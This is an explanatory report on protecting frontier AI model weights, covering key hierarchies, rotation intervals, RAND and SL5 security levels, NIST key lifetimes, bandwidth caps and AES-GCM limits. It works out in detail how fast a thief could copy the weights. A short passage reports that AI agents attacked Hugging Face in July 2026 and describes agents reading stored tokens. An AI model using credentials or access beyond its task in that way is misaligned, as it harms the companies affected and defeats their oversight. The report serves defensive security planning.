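# Key length and rotation for the long-lived credentials that guard AI model weights

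## The keys and credentials around model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion of them, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic. The files that hold them reach terabytes. Many companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, keep the weights secret and sell access over a network. Anyone who copies the weights doesn't need to buy that access. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, lists only two other requirements for running a stolen model. These are computing power, which then cost an estimated less than half a cent for about 750 words of text, and the model's architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights themselves.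 By comparison, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

Companies encrypt the weights, so that a copy is useless without the key, and require a credential from every person or program that reads them. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, token, certificate or private key. Keys and credentials can last from minutes to years. Companies choose their length and lifetime separately, and each protects against a different kind of theft.

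### From storage to the accelerator

A weight file begins in storage, where a data-encryption key has turned it into ciphertext. The same key encrypts and decrypts. With AES, the standard cipher for such work, it is 128, 192 or 256 bits long. Leaving that key beside the file in readable form would defeat the purpose, so a second key, the key-wrapping key, encrypts it, and a third may encrypt the second. Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, lay such keys out as a tree. Write W for the weights, D for the data-encryption key, K for the key-wrapping key and H for the key at the top. The storage system then keeps three things:

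$$C = \mathrm{Enc}_D(W), \qquad d = \mathrm{Wrap}_K(D), \qquad k = \mathrm{Wrap}_H(K)$$

When a server needs the weights, H unwraps k to yield K, K unwraps d to yield D, and D decrypts C. These layers let the company change K without re-encrypting terabytes of ciphertext. It unwraps D, which is at most 32 bytes long, and wraps it again under the new key.

A thief who steals the data key D can decrypt the model only if they also have the encrypted weights C. The wrapping key K opens every data key wrapped under it, and Barker and Barker advise limiting how many keys one wrapping key covers. The top key H opens the entire tree, so it belongs either offline, in a safe that needs two people to open, or in a hardware security module (HSM). An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that generates and stores keys and performs operations with them on request. Its sensors watch for changes in voltage and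 temperature that might indicate tampering, and the device erases its secrets if they detect a break-in. The HSM is designed to keep H from leaving in readable form, but an intruder who controls a server with permission to send requests can still use the HSM to unwrap K and obtain it, so other controls are needed to prevent misuse of H.

The file travels from storage to a server with accelerators, the chips that run the model. A session key protects it on the way. The two machines agree on that key for one connection and then discard it, so a thief who obtains it can read only that connection's traffic. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) distinguishes data in storage and data moving across a network from data in use, which ordinary encryption doesn't protect. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, the chip needs the actual numbers to multiply them, and methods for computing on encrypted data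 are still too immature for models of this size. Some machine therefore has to receive D and decrypt the weights.

Confidential computing is meant to control which machine can decrypt the weights. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the model provider ships the weights encrypted, and the data centre operator starts a sealed virtual machine on approved hardware. The hardware then signs a statement of exactly which code is running, a step called attestation. A key-release service sends the model key only if the statement satisfies its policy. Plaintext weights exist only in the protected memory of the processor and the accelerator.

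This adds one more key to the chain, the private key the hardware uses to sign its attestations. The scheme, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it, depends on that key staying secret, since an attacker who held it could forge an attestation and have the model key delivered to software of the attacker's choice. *Tessera* (2026), a design for accelerators in consumer-type devices, also depends on a private key in hardware, stored in fuses on each device's chip. The developer encrypts each model under its own random 256-bit AES key, then encrypts that key for the individual device and delivers it. The developer can change the model key at any time, but changing the device key requires replacing the chip.

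Even with all these protections in place, the weights are readable in the accelerator's memory while the model runs, so the length and age of the storage keys make no difference to a thief who reads the weights there. *CloakLM* (2026) describes common serving software that keeps the weights in memory permanently, in large unbroken blocks, and warns that physical probing or bypassing the firmware can recover them even on hardware built for confidential computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that most confidential computing still covers only the main processor, and that frontier-scale models need the protection extended to the accelerators. Anthropic said it was "researching and building" confidential inference when it released the design paper.

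The private half of a signing key makes signatures, and the public half lets others check them. Companies sign the software that runs on their servers. Where the release of a model key depends on such a signature, a thief with the signing key can pass off a malicious program as the company's own. The root key is at the top of the chain of trust, and its public half is built into the systems that rely on it. A thief with the root key can create new signing keys that all those systems accept. Recovery is slow because, as Barker and Barker note, every user of the system must install a new public half, typically through expensive physical procedures.

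Login systems also use signing keys. After an employee logs in, the identity service issues a signed token that other services accept instead of a password. Anyone who steals the signing key can forge a valid token for any account the service covers, including accounts with access to the weights.

Of the items on the path, the access credentials of engineers and programs may be the most useful to steal. Storage services commonly decrypt files automatically for any reader with permission, so a thief who presents a permitted reader's credential receives plaintext without needing D, K or H. Many of these credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. An older post, OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, describes one response, in which access to storage that contains weights needs approval from several people and expires after a set time. Such controls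 protect only the copies in that storage. Thiergart (2025) observed in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that researchers' own machines and laptops sometimes still held weights.

### Strength, lifetime and kinds of thief

A key has a security strength of n bits if breaking it takes about 2^n operations. At 128 bits, a machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and each further bit doubles the time. A key's cryptoperiod is the period during which its owner authorizes its use. Rotation means replacing a key or credential with a new one and no longer accepting the old one. If the old one still works after a new one is issued, anyone who stole it can keep using it. Revocation ends a credential's validity before its planned expiry, usually because someone may have stolen it. The exposure window runs from the theft to the moment systems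 stop accepting the stolen credential.

Strength works against a thief who computes the key, and lifetime against one who copies it.

| Who | Usual route | Does a longer key help? | Does a shorter life help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Tricked, guessed or exposed credentials | Only against guessing | Yes, once the intruder has lost access |
| Insider | Access granted for the job | No | Mainly after the person leaves |
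| Supplier | Equipment, code or access it provides | No | Only for credentials the supplier holds |
| State service | Any of these, for years, plus physical access | Rarely | Little while the intrusion lasts |
| AI agent acting without authorization | Credentials within reach of its task | No | Yes, if they expire with the task |
| Codebreaker | Computing the key | Yes | For signing keys; not for ciphertext already copied |

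Key length is the main defence against only one of the attackers listed, the codebreaker, who is probably the least likely to succeed. Barker and Barker judge that, with approved algorithms and key sizes, breaking into a system can take less time and fewer resources than attacking the cryptography. That would no longer hold for today's public-key algorithms if an attacker had a large quantum computer. Drawing on the literature and interviews with 32 experts, RAND lists 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories that range from bribery to military takeover. Few of them involve the strength of a key; password cracking and flaws in encryption or authentication come closest.

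RAND's experts disagreed about much, but they broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An employee who needs the weights is entitled to the current credential, so rotation doesn't remove their access. Companies therefore use monitoring and require approval from several people. OpenAI (2025) lists insider-threat safeguards among its investments to protect unreleased weights. Suppliers pose a related problem because their code and equipment can already be inside the system that receives each new key.

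A state intelligence service differs from other attackers in how much time it can spend on an intrusion. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions persist for years before discovery, and eight of the 38 attack methods it lists are probably feasible only for the two most capable classes of attacker. RAND bases its scale of security levels for weights on these differences in capability.

AI agents are the newest risk to these credentials. Thiergart argues for treating capable models inside a data centre as a novel type of insider, one that may act with an unfamiliar degree of autonomy. This became less speculative in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI afterwards paused some frontier-model runs in its research clusters and raised the security standards for the environments where it trains and tests models. An agent that can read a configuration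 file can read any token stored in it. If the token expires when the task ends, the agent can do less afterwards, but it can still do a good deal in the minutes before expiry.

### How long a stolen credential works

Suppose a company replaces a credential every T days, and a thief copies it once, at a moment unrelated to the schedule. If t days have passed since the last replacement, T − t remain. Every value of t between 0 and T is equally likely, so the average exposure window is

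$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt = \frac{T}{2}$$

and the longest possible window is T. A thief who can choose the moment will steal the credential just after a replacement and get nearly all of T.

If the company discovers the theft after D days and revokes the credential at once, the window closes at the revocation or the scheduled replacement, whichever comes first. If D is no longer than T, the window then averages D − D²/(2T) days. The window is longer if the intruder keeps access to the place where the system reads its credentials and takes each new one as it arrives. If the intruder stays for P days, the window lasts P days plus the remaining life of the last credential taken. That averages P + T/2 days, unless the company revokes that credential too.

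| Replaced every | Average window | Longest window | Average, if revoked after 10 days | Average, if the intruder stays 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 182.5 days | 365 days | 9.9 days | 382.5 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 9.4 days | 245 days |
| 1 day | 0.5 days | 1 day | 0.5 days | 200.5 days |

Moving from yearly to quarterly replacement shortens a thief's access by about 137 days on average if nobody notices the theft, and by about ten hours if somebody notices within ten days. If the intruder stays in the system, even daily replacement removes only the access after the first 200 days, which are the same in every row of the table. Barker and Barker call undetected compromise the worst form. They also forbid computing the new key from the old one, which could let a thief who knows the method compute the new key too.

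How long a stolen credential stays valid matters only relative to how long it takes to copy the weights. Copying one terabyte at one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about two hours and thirteen minutes. If a credential is stolen at a random time, daily replacement would interrupt the copy about 9 percent of the time, and replacement every 90 days would interrupt it about 0.1 percent of the time. At ten megabits per second, the same copy takes more than nine days. Daily replacement would then prevent a full copy after any one-time theft, provided the storage service checks the credential again during the transfer. Limits on outgoing traffic and short credential lives therefore reinforce each other. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, a trade-press report on the older OpenAI post, lists restrictions on outgoing traffic among the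 company's protections for unreleased weights.

### Why copied weights stay stolen

Replacing a stolen login credential locks the thief out of the system, though the thief may keep whatever was already taken. Changing keys doesn't help once a thief has a decrypted copy of the weights, because the thief can run the model on machines the company doesn't control. The thief can also remove the safety training, as Thiergart points out. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already been "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports on Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

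If a thief steals an encrypted copy of the weights, the company has more to protect, and for longer. Suppose the thief has C, d and k but none of the keys. If the company now replaces K, it rewraps D in its own storage, but the old K still opens the thief's d. The company must therefore destroy every copy of the old K or keep it secret for as long as the weights are worth stealing. Even destroying it is not enough, because rewrapping leaves D unchanged, and a thief who later obtains the new K and the newly wrapped D can decrypt the stolen copy. To prevent this, the company has to encrypt the weights again under a new D and destroy every copy of the old one, including backups, before anyone takes it.

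## Security requirements written for frontier AI developers

The key length and protection a company needs depend on which attackers it wants to stop. RAND's five security levels are based on that choice. A company at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can probably stop most professionals who are looking for an easy target. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders. SL4 covers the standard operations of leading intelligence services, and the most capable states can run more than 100 of these a year. SL5 covers the few operations those states prioritize most. Each level includes every measure from the levels below it.

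To place a security measure on the scale, RAND asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with a given attack on an average technology company. It assigned measures against that attack to the lowest level whose attackers had more than about a 20 percent chance of success, then adjusted the levels over several rounds of consultation. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The requirements at SL4 and SL5 therefore have weaker support than those at lower levels.

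In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants frontier developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, version 0.1. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and methods years ahead of public knowledge.

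The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many of these controls leave values blank, such as how often to repeat a check, and an overlay fills in some of them. Thiergart and colleagues cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Each organization chooses its own value for any blank they leave unfilled.

### Key length and password rotation in RAND's levels

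At SL1, RAND asks for at least 128-bit encryption of the weights, both in storage and on any untrusted network. SL2 raises the storage minimum to 256 bits and requires every key to be kept in a key management system, so that none is stored on disk in readable form. From SL3 on, the machines that hold keys must not be used for less sensitive work or shared with other organizations. At SL4, the key that encrypts the weights is generated inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor, and never leaves it. This environment runs only signed code, which RAND wants the company to have audited, and that code can output only the model's answers.

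RAND's SL5 adds a ban on key recovery, so a company that loses a key to the weights permanently loses whatever that key encrypted. A spare key could be stolen, and an impostor could persuade someone to carry out a recovery procedure.

The rules for passwords address length and rotation most directly. RAND's example for SL2 is a password with 60 bits of entropy, or 2^60 equally likely possibilities, replaced every several months. SL4 raises the minimum to 128 bits for both passwords and keys.

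If a thief copies a company's file of scrambled passwords and tests ten billion guesses a second on their own machines, trying all 2^60 possible passwords takes 3.7 years. A password that changes every few months will usually be out of use before the thief finds it. At a trillion guesses a second, the search takes 13 days and the change comes too late. A 128-bit password or key is beyond any such search, so it does not need rotation as a defence against guessing.

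RAND's shortest lifetime applies to the logins of people who work with the weights. SL2 requires them to confirm their login with a hardware security key, a small physical device, either at every sensitive action or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last confirmation. With a 60-second limit, a thief who takes over a logged-in session has about a minute before needing the device as well. At SL3 nobody keeps permanent access, and employees must renew their permissions "periodically", but RAND doesn't say how often. RAND gives no interval at any level for replacing the keys that encrypt the weights.

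### Two people for one key

Dual authorization requires two people to approve an action before a system carries it out. It first appears in RAND's scale at SL3, the level that deals with insiders. At least two people must approve each change to sensitive code. Copying the full weights, for example to a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. RAND also allows at most 100 people to run their own code against the weights with limited output, at most 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 to make copies.

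Thiergart and colleagues explicitly apply the two-person rule to keys. They let each organization list the actions that need two people, with emphasis on operations that involve the most sensitive models or the keys protecting them. For any operation on the weights, one of the two must be a custodian, someone who has passed the draft's strictest vetting. They say the rule is particularly important because a private company can't vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can.

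They name two ways to enforce it. In an approval workflow, software waits for two people to consent before it releases the key. In split knowledge, neither person ever has the key alone. The simplest version takes a key K, generates a random number R of the same length, and gives each person one share:

$$s_1 = R, \qquad s_2 = K \oplus R, \qquad s_1 \oplus s_2 = K$$

The symbol ⊕ means combining two strings bit by bit, so that equal bits give 0 and different bits give 1. Either share alone fits every possible key equally well, so a thief who has only one learns nothing about K. The company can also draw a new R and hand out new shares without changing K or re-encrypting anything. If both holders destroy their old shares, a thief with one old share and one new one still learns nothing about K. Rotating the shares this way takes almost no work, even when K protects terabytes of data.

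An approval workflow is easier to run but depends on the software that counts the approvals. RAND warns that nobody should be able to bypass the approval check, whether through an override command, by opening the files directly, or through a flaw in the program. Split knowledge also has a weak point, because the machine that combines the two shares holds the whole of K.

Dual authorization stops someone who has stolen one engineer's credential from copying the weights. It protects much less against a stolen machine credential, because a server that runs the model reads the weights every time it starts, and a company is unlikely to have two people approve each start. For that case, both documents rely on restricting what the machine can run and how much data can leave it.

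### Keys built into the accelerator

A running model's weights are readable in the accelerator's memory, so Thiergart and colleagues try to keep the rest of the server from reaching them. They give each accelerator a secure element, a protected store for the keys used to decrypt incoming data and sign attestations. NIST's control lets an organization choose its own safeguards for stored keys, but they choose the stricter option, a hardware-protected key store that the host (the server containing the accelerator) can't read.

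When encrypted weights arrive, the accelerator blocks the host's access to the memory it will use, then decrypts them. It encrypts any outgoing data before restoring access, so an intruder with full control of the host should see only ciphertext. The accelerators also encrypt what they send one another, because a large model runs across many chips and a spy could tap the connections between them.

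Each chip proves its identity with a key that the manufacturer embeds in it, for instance in fuses, as in *Tessera*. Accelerators use these keys to check one another before they exchange data, and remote parties can demand an attestation before they send anything sensitive. A fused key has to be long enough to stay secure for the life of the chip. If a thief extracts one, the company can respond by no longer trusting that chip, but the draft contains no procedure for this. The draft does call for tamper protection around every part of the chip that handles readable data, and suggests that the chip might erase its secrets when it detects an attack.

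The accelerators also accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, and they check the signature using keys built in at the factory. The authors point out that anyone who can modify the firmware can disable the memory isolation, the attestation and the encrypted data paths. A thief who had the manufacturer's signing key and could deliver the firmware could do this to every chip that trusts the key. The AI developer doesn't hold that key and can't replace it, so its security depends on how the manufacturer manages its keys.

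Chips of this kind may not be available in time. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on the server's main processor, and that commercial designs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. They urge developers to approach chipmakers while a chip is still being designed, because nobody can add such features later.

### Two encryptors in series

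Thiergart and colleagues require an organization at SL5 to put two network encryptors from different suppliers, one after the other, on every connection between sites such as offices and data centres. An encryptor sits at the edge of a site and encrypts everything leaving it. The second device encrypts the first one's output again, so an eavesdropper needs to defeat both. The draft takes this practice from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which calls it the "Rule of Two". It guards against a flaw in one supplier's firmware, hardware or key management, provided the two devices don't share a key.

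Each encryptor must be validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic devices. The level describes how well the device protects its keys. At Level 3, the device must identify each operator individually and respond to attempts to open it. A device can reach Level 3 with either 128-bit or 256-bit AES keys, because the level doesn't depend on key length. The standard has only four levels, so RAND presumably made a mistake when it asked for an enclosure at "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3 for its own SL5.

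Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that two encryptors are enough. They list as an open question whether any long-distance connection can withstand a state attacker, even with several validated devices in series. To avoid relying on the encryptors to protect the weights, they prohibit direct network connections between machines that hold weights at different sites and require large transfers between those machines to travel on encrypted physical media.

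### The missing figures

| | Key length | Rotation interval | Key storage | Dual authorization | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL1 | 128-bit encryption of weights | None given | None given | None given | Quick removal of compromised accounts, no deadline |
| RAND, SL2 | 256-bit encryption of stored weights; 60-bit passwords | Passwords every several months (example); none for keys | Key management system | None given | Remote deactivation of lost devices |
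| RAND, SL3 | No change | Permissions "periodically"; none for keys | Dedicated machines | For sensitive code and copies of the weights | Nothing added |
| RAND, SL4 | 128 bits of entropy for passwords and keys | Nothing added | Weight key only inside a trusted execution environment | Nothing added | Nothing added |
| RAND, SL5 | 256-bit encryption for data taken off an isolated network | Nothing added | No recovery route | For any data leaving an isolated network | Nothing added |
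| SL5 draft | None given | None given for keys | Hardware-protected store in each accelerator | For operations on weights, with one custodian | Suspension of a person's access; none given for keys |

None of the draft's controls, including those on communications, sets a key length or rotation interval. The device identification control specifies how accelerators must prove their identity but not how strong their keys should be. Thiergart and colleagues refer to SC-12, NIST's control on managing keys, for signing the code that runs near the weights, but they fill in no values for it. The only cryptography question in their appendix of open questions is whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is sufficient or whether companies need encryptors certified by the NSA for government use.

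Later versions may include some of these figures. The authors plan to build the complete standard on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information, and this could add requirements for keys. For now they leave most uses of cryptography to existing frameworks and each organization's own policy.

The requirements set intervals for checks on people but no expiry date for keys. A company must rescreen its ordinary staff every 18 months and the custodians who help guard the keys every 13 months, and must review its access agreements every year.

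### The bandwidth cap and stolen credentials

The draft's main protection against a stolen credential is a limit on how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues describe a company network with no connection to the outside world. It contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks that store the weights and run the model. Hardware at the boundary of each enclave caps the outgoing data rate. The cap applies whatever credential the thief presents, even if nobody notices the theft.

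If transfers are capped at a rate of B and a stolen credential remains valid for L more days, the thief can take at most B × L. At a cap of 10 megabits per second, or 108 GB a day, copying 2 TB of weights takes about 18.5 days. A thief with a new 90-day credential could take up to 9.7 TB, or nearly five full copies. A one-day credential limits the theft to 108 GB, or 5.4 percent of the weights, but a thief who can renew it could copy the whole model with nineteen consecutive credentials.

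The thief also has to share the connection with legitimate traffic. If that traffic normally uses 80 percent of the cap and the thief doesn't want to disturb it, copying the weights takes about 93 days, slightly longer than the 90-day credential lasts. The thief would then still have to move the data from the enclave's surroundings to the outside world.

The figure of 10 megabits per second is only an assumption, because Thiergart and colleagues list the right threshold among their open questions. RAND does offer examples. It suggests that some interfaces at SL3 release no more than 1 percent of the size of the weights in a year, and that all network connections at SL4 together release no more than, say, 5 percent. At SL5 no more than 50 GB a month may leave a completely isolated network by any route. For 2 TB of weights these limits are far tighter:

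| Cap | Average rate | Time for a full copy | Taken in 1 day | Taken in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 108 GB | 9.7 TB |
| 50 GB a month | 152 kbit/s | 3.3 years | 1.6 GB | 148 GB |
| 5 percent a year | 25 kbit/s | 20 years | 0.27 GB | 25 GB |
| 1 percent a year | 5 kbit/s | 100 years | 0.05 GB | 4.9 GB |

Under RAND's cap of 5 percent of the file per year, a thief with a 90-day credential gets just over 1 percent. A cap that tight provides most of the protection that rotation would otherwise have to provide. At 10 megabits per second, the thief could get anything from a small fraction of the model to several copies, depending on how long the credential lasts.

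These calculations assume that a thief needs all 2 TB of the weights, an assumption RAND advises against. A thief can store each weight in 4 bits and still have a decent model. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, 2 TB shrinks to 500 GB, which takes under five days to copy over a 10-megabit connection. Many large models also consist of separate parts, only some of which work on any given input, and RAND thinks perhaps a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of 500 GB is 125 GB, slightly more than a thief could copy over that connection before a one-day credential expires. RAND recommends setting limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

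That advice matters more when an intrusion lasts for years. Under a cap of 5 percent a year, an intruder who stays for three years can take 300 GB. That is 15 percent of the full file, but it is more than the 200 GB that would count as the whole model under RAND's tenfold discount. If the 5 percent were calculated on 200 GB, the same intruder could take only 30 GB.

In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues write that the cap can work only if the weights are much larger than the output that must legitimately cross the boundary, and that otherwise the company needs other controls. They don't specify the period over which to compare the output with the weights, though the result depends heavily on it. A 10-megabit-per-second connection in constant use carries 39 TB a year, about twenty times the size of the model in the example. A cap that allows that much output delays a thief by weeks at most.

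A tight cap, on the other hand, leaves little capacity for customers. At six bytes a word, 10 megabits per second carries about 208,000 words a second, while a cap of 5 percent of 2 TB a year allows about 530 words a second. A public chat service would reach the lower limit with a few dozen simultaneous readers. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful for prevention and that legitimate users would hardly notice them, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

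Thiergart and colleagues instead consider a laboratory that uses its best model mainly for its own research. They suggest keeping the output small, for example by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or by having the model send out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside carry out. Training one model across several sites would be much harder, and they offer only a speculative example, in which couriers carry the day's updates between sites on physical media.

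### Who should set the intervals

The best reason for leaving rotation out of a first draft is that a company can change a credential's lifetime in an afternoon, whereas replacing a chip with the wrong key store takes years. Thiergart and colleagues set out to start with the items that take longest to change, so the lack of rotation intervals doesn't mean they consider rotation unimportant.

There is also a case for never setting a single rotation interval. The keys range from session keys that last for one connection to fused keys that nobody can change, so no one interval would suit them all. Replacing a key also carries risk, because under RAND's ban on recovery, a mistake could destroy the only way to read a copy of the weights. Each scheduled replacement is another chance to make that mistake. RAND warns more generally that detailed rules can distract from an organization's particular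 needs.

The case for fixed rotation intervals rests on public harm and ease of inspection. RAND observes that organizations left to define their own requirements can reach wildly different ideas of what robust security takes. It finds this reasonable where a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem where a theft would harm the public. An outsider can check whether a company replaced a credential within 30 days, but can hardly check whether it did so as often as appropriate. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer may certify its sites, so a company could choose an interval and then approve its own choice. The draft itself raises the question of whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

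Different keys need different rotation intervals, but a standard can still specify them by giving one lifetime for each type of key, as NIST's general guideline on key management does. A standard can also offer figures as examples without making them compliance requirements, as RAND's security levels do.

The draft leaves both the lifetime of access credentials and the data rate open, apart from the general aim of making theft infeasible within an acceptable time. As a compromise, a standard could fix the most data that one stolen credential may yield and let each company choose the combination of lifetime and rate that suits its work. This would also give inspectors a number to test. If the limit were 1 percent of the discounted size of 200 GB, or 2 GB, a company that wanted a 10-megabit-per-second connection would need credentials that expire within 27 minutes. With one-day credentials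 it could allow 185 kilobits per second, and with 90-day credentials only about 2 kilobits per second. The company would still need a separate limit on the total data that leaves in a year, because an intruder who stays inside and collects each new credential would escape the rule.

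## NIST's limits on key lifetime, applied to an encrypted weight store

NIST Special Publication 800-57 Part 1, a general guideline on key management, gives a lifetime for each type of key. NIST writes it for US federal agencies, but other organizations may follow it voluntarily. NIST's *Key Management* page, last updated in December 2025, lists Revision 5 (Elaine Barker, 2020) as the current version and Revision 6 (Barker and Barker) as a draft. NIST released the draft on December 5, 2025, and accepted comments until February 5, 2026. The two revisions give the same lifetimes for private signature and authentication keys but different ones for the keys that encrypt stored data, which matter most for weights.

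A key that both encrypts and decrypts has one period when its owner may use it to encrypt data and another when the owner may use it to decrypt that data. The decryption period often lasts longer, because people need to read stored files long after they were written.

| Key | Use around the weights | Period suggested in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Private signature key | Signs software | 1 to 3 years |
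| Private authentication key | Proves the identity of a person or machine | 1 to 2 years |
| Authorization key | Proves permission to use a resource | No more than 2 years |
| Key-derivation key | Generates other keys | About 1 year |
| Data-encryption key for network traffic | Protects weights on the way to a server | Encrypts for a day or a week if traffic is heavy, otherwise up to 2 years; decrypts for up to 3 years more |
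| Data-encryption key for stored data | Encrypts the weight files | Encrypts a limited amount of data; decrypts for as long as anyone needs the data or it must stay secret |
| Key-wrapping key for stored keys | Encrypts the data-encryption keys | Wraps a limited number of keys; unwraps for as long as anyone needs them |

Barker and Barker call these periods "rough order-of-magnitude guidelines", so a company that picks 18 months where they suggest a year is not ignoring their advice. They are stricter about the end of a signing key's life, when the owner must destroy the private key. The public key can still be used to check old signatures for several years. If a trusted service timestamped a signature, a reader can also tell that it was made before the private key expired.

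In Revision 5, Barker set time limits on the keys that protect stored data. A company could use a data-encryption key to encrypt large volumes for about a day or a week, or smaller volumes for up to two years, and then to decrypt for no more than three years after that. She gave key-wrapping keys the same limits, depending on how many keys they wrapped. A company typically encrypts a finished model once and then only reads it, so under Revision 5 it would have to re-encrypt the weights after about three years. Barker and Barker drop that deadline in the draft, but note that data with a very long life may still need a new key or a stronger algorithm.

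Instead of the deadline, they suggest limiting each data-encryption key to, for example, a single file or disk sector, so that a stolen key exposes little. A per-file limit doesn't help a company that keeps a whole model in one file. If the company splits the model into 100 equal files, each with its own key, a thief with one data key can read only 1 percent of the weights. A server that runs the entire model still needs all 100 keys, but if the model runs across several machines, each could receive only the keys for its own part.

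### Why the periods depend on access

All these periods assume an approved algorithm and a long enough key. Barker and Barker base the periods more on how well an organization controls access to its keys than on algorithm strength. They explain that the main reason to choose one year over two is that someone is more likely to gain unauthorized access to a key in two years than in one.

If a thief has a 5 percent chance of copying a key in any given year, a key used for three years has a 14 percent chance of being copied while in use. Over six years, however, the company has the same 26 percent chance of losing at least one key, whether it uses two keys for three years each or six keys for one year each. Shorter periods only reduce what a thief gains from each stolen key. The reduction is large for a signing key, because the thief can't sign anything once systems stop accepting the key. It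 is much smaller for the key to a weight file, because the next key protects the same weights.

Several factors in the draft are reasons for short periods at a frontier AI company. Many machines may share a key, there may be many copies of it, and the staff with access to it may change often. Attackers may be well funded, and the weights may stay valuable for years. Other factors allow a longer period, such as strong tamper-resistant hardware, a restricted building, or a high cost of replacement. These factors conflict for H, the key at the top of the tree. The damage from losing H is a reason to keep its period short, but H also has the best protection and is the hardest key to replace.

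Barker and Barker warn that short key lifetimes can increase the risk of exposure when people distribute keys by hand, because each change is another chance to make a mistake. With strong cryptography in hardware, a few well-controlled changes may be safer than many careless ones.

Whether that warning applies depends on what the key does. Suppose a thief has a 1 percent chance per year of copying a key, and each manual change adds 0.5 percent. The chance of a leak is then about 1.5 percent a year with one change a year, and about 7 percent with a change every month. If the key is H and the thief already has a copy of the encrypted store, a leak of the H that protects that copy lets the thief decrypt the weights immediately, even if the company planned to replace the key soon. Frequent manual changes are a bad choice in this case, because they add chances for a leak and don't recover anything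 the thief has copied.

A signing key with the same chances of leaking benefits from monthly changes, because a thief can use it only until it expires. If a key that leaks during a change stays valid for its full life, changing keys monthly instead of yearly cuts the expected time a thief holds a working key from 3.7 to 2.0 days per year.

### What AES-256-GCM allows

How much data one key can safely encrypt depends on the cipher and how the company uses it. A common choice is AES-256-GCM, which is AES with a 256-bit key in Galois/Counter Mode (GCM). GCM encrypts a message and adds a tag, a short check value that exposes any later tampering. Each message needs a nonce, a 96-bit number that must not repeat under the same key.

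To encrypt a message, GCM joins the nonce to a 32-bit counter and encrypts the two together with AES. It combines the result with 16 bytes of the message, adds one to the counter, and moves on to the next 16 bytes. The counter has only 2^32 values, so the longest possible message is about

$$2^{32} \times 16 \text{ bytes} = 2^{36} \text{ bytes} = 64 \text{ GiB}$$

which is 68.7 GB. A 2 TB file therefore has to be split into at least 30 messages.

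A limit on the number of messages comes from the nonces. If software picks them at random, two will eventually match. Anyone who has both ciphertexts can then combine them to cancel out the encryption:

$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = P_1 \oplus P_2$$

Here P₁ and P₂ are the two original messages. A match exposes how two pieces of the weights differ and can help an attacker forge messages that pass the tag check, but it doesn't reveal the AES key.

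Gueron (2024), in *DNDK-GCM*, a proposal for making GCM keys last longer, puts the chance of a match among Q random nonces at no more than Q²/2^97. NIST's standard for GCM, SP 800-38D, requires that chance to stay at or below 2^−32, or about one in 4.3 billion. Solving for Q gives

$$\frac{Q^2}{2^{97}} \le 2^{-32} \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q \le 2^{32.5}$$

NIST sets a slightly lower limit for random nonces, 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) messages per key. AWS gives its customers the same limits of 2^32 messages per key and about 64 GiB per message.

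For 2 TB of weights, the number of messages depends on the size of the pieces:

| Size of each piece | Messages for 2 TB | Share of the limit | Full encryptions allowed under one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GiB | 30 | Almost none | 143 million |
| 1 MiB | 1.9 million | 0.04 percent | 2,251 |
| 4 KiB | 488 million | 11 percent | 8 |
| 466 bytes | 4.3 billion | Almost 100 percent | 1 |

If the file is encrypted in 1 MiB pieces, a convenient size for loading and checking it in parts, the chance that any nonce repeats is about one in 44 quadrillion. The nonces and tags add only 53 MB to the file. Reading the weights doesn't count toward the limit, because decryption needs no new nonces. The cipher therefore doesn't require the company to replace the key on a finished model, even after decades.

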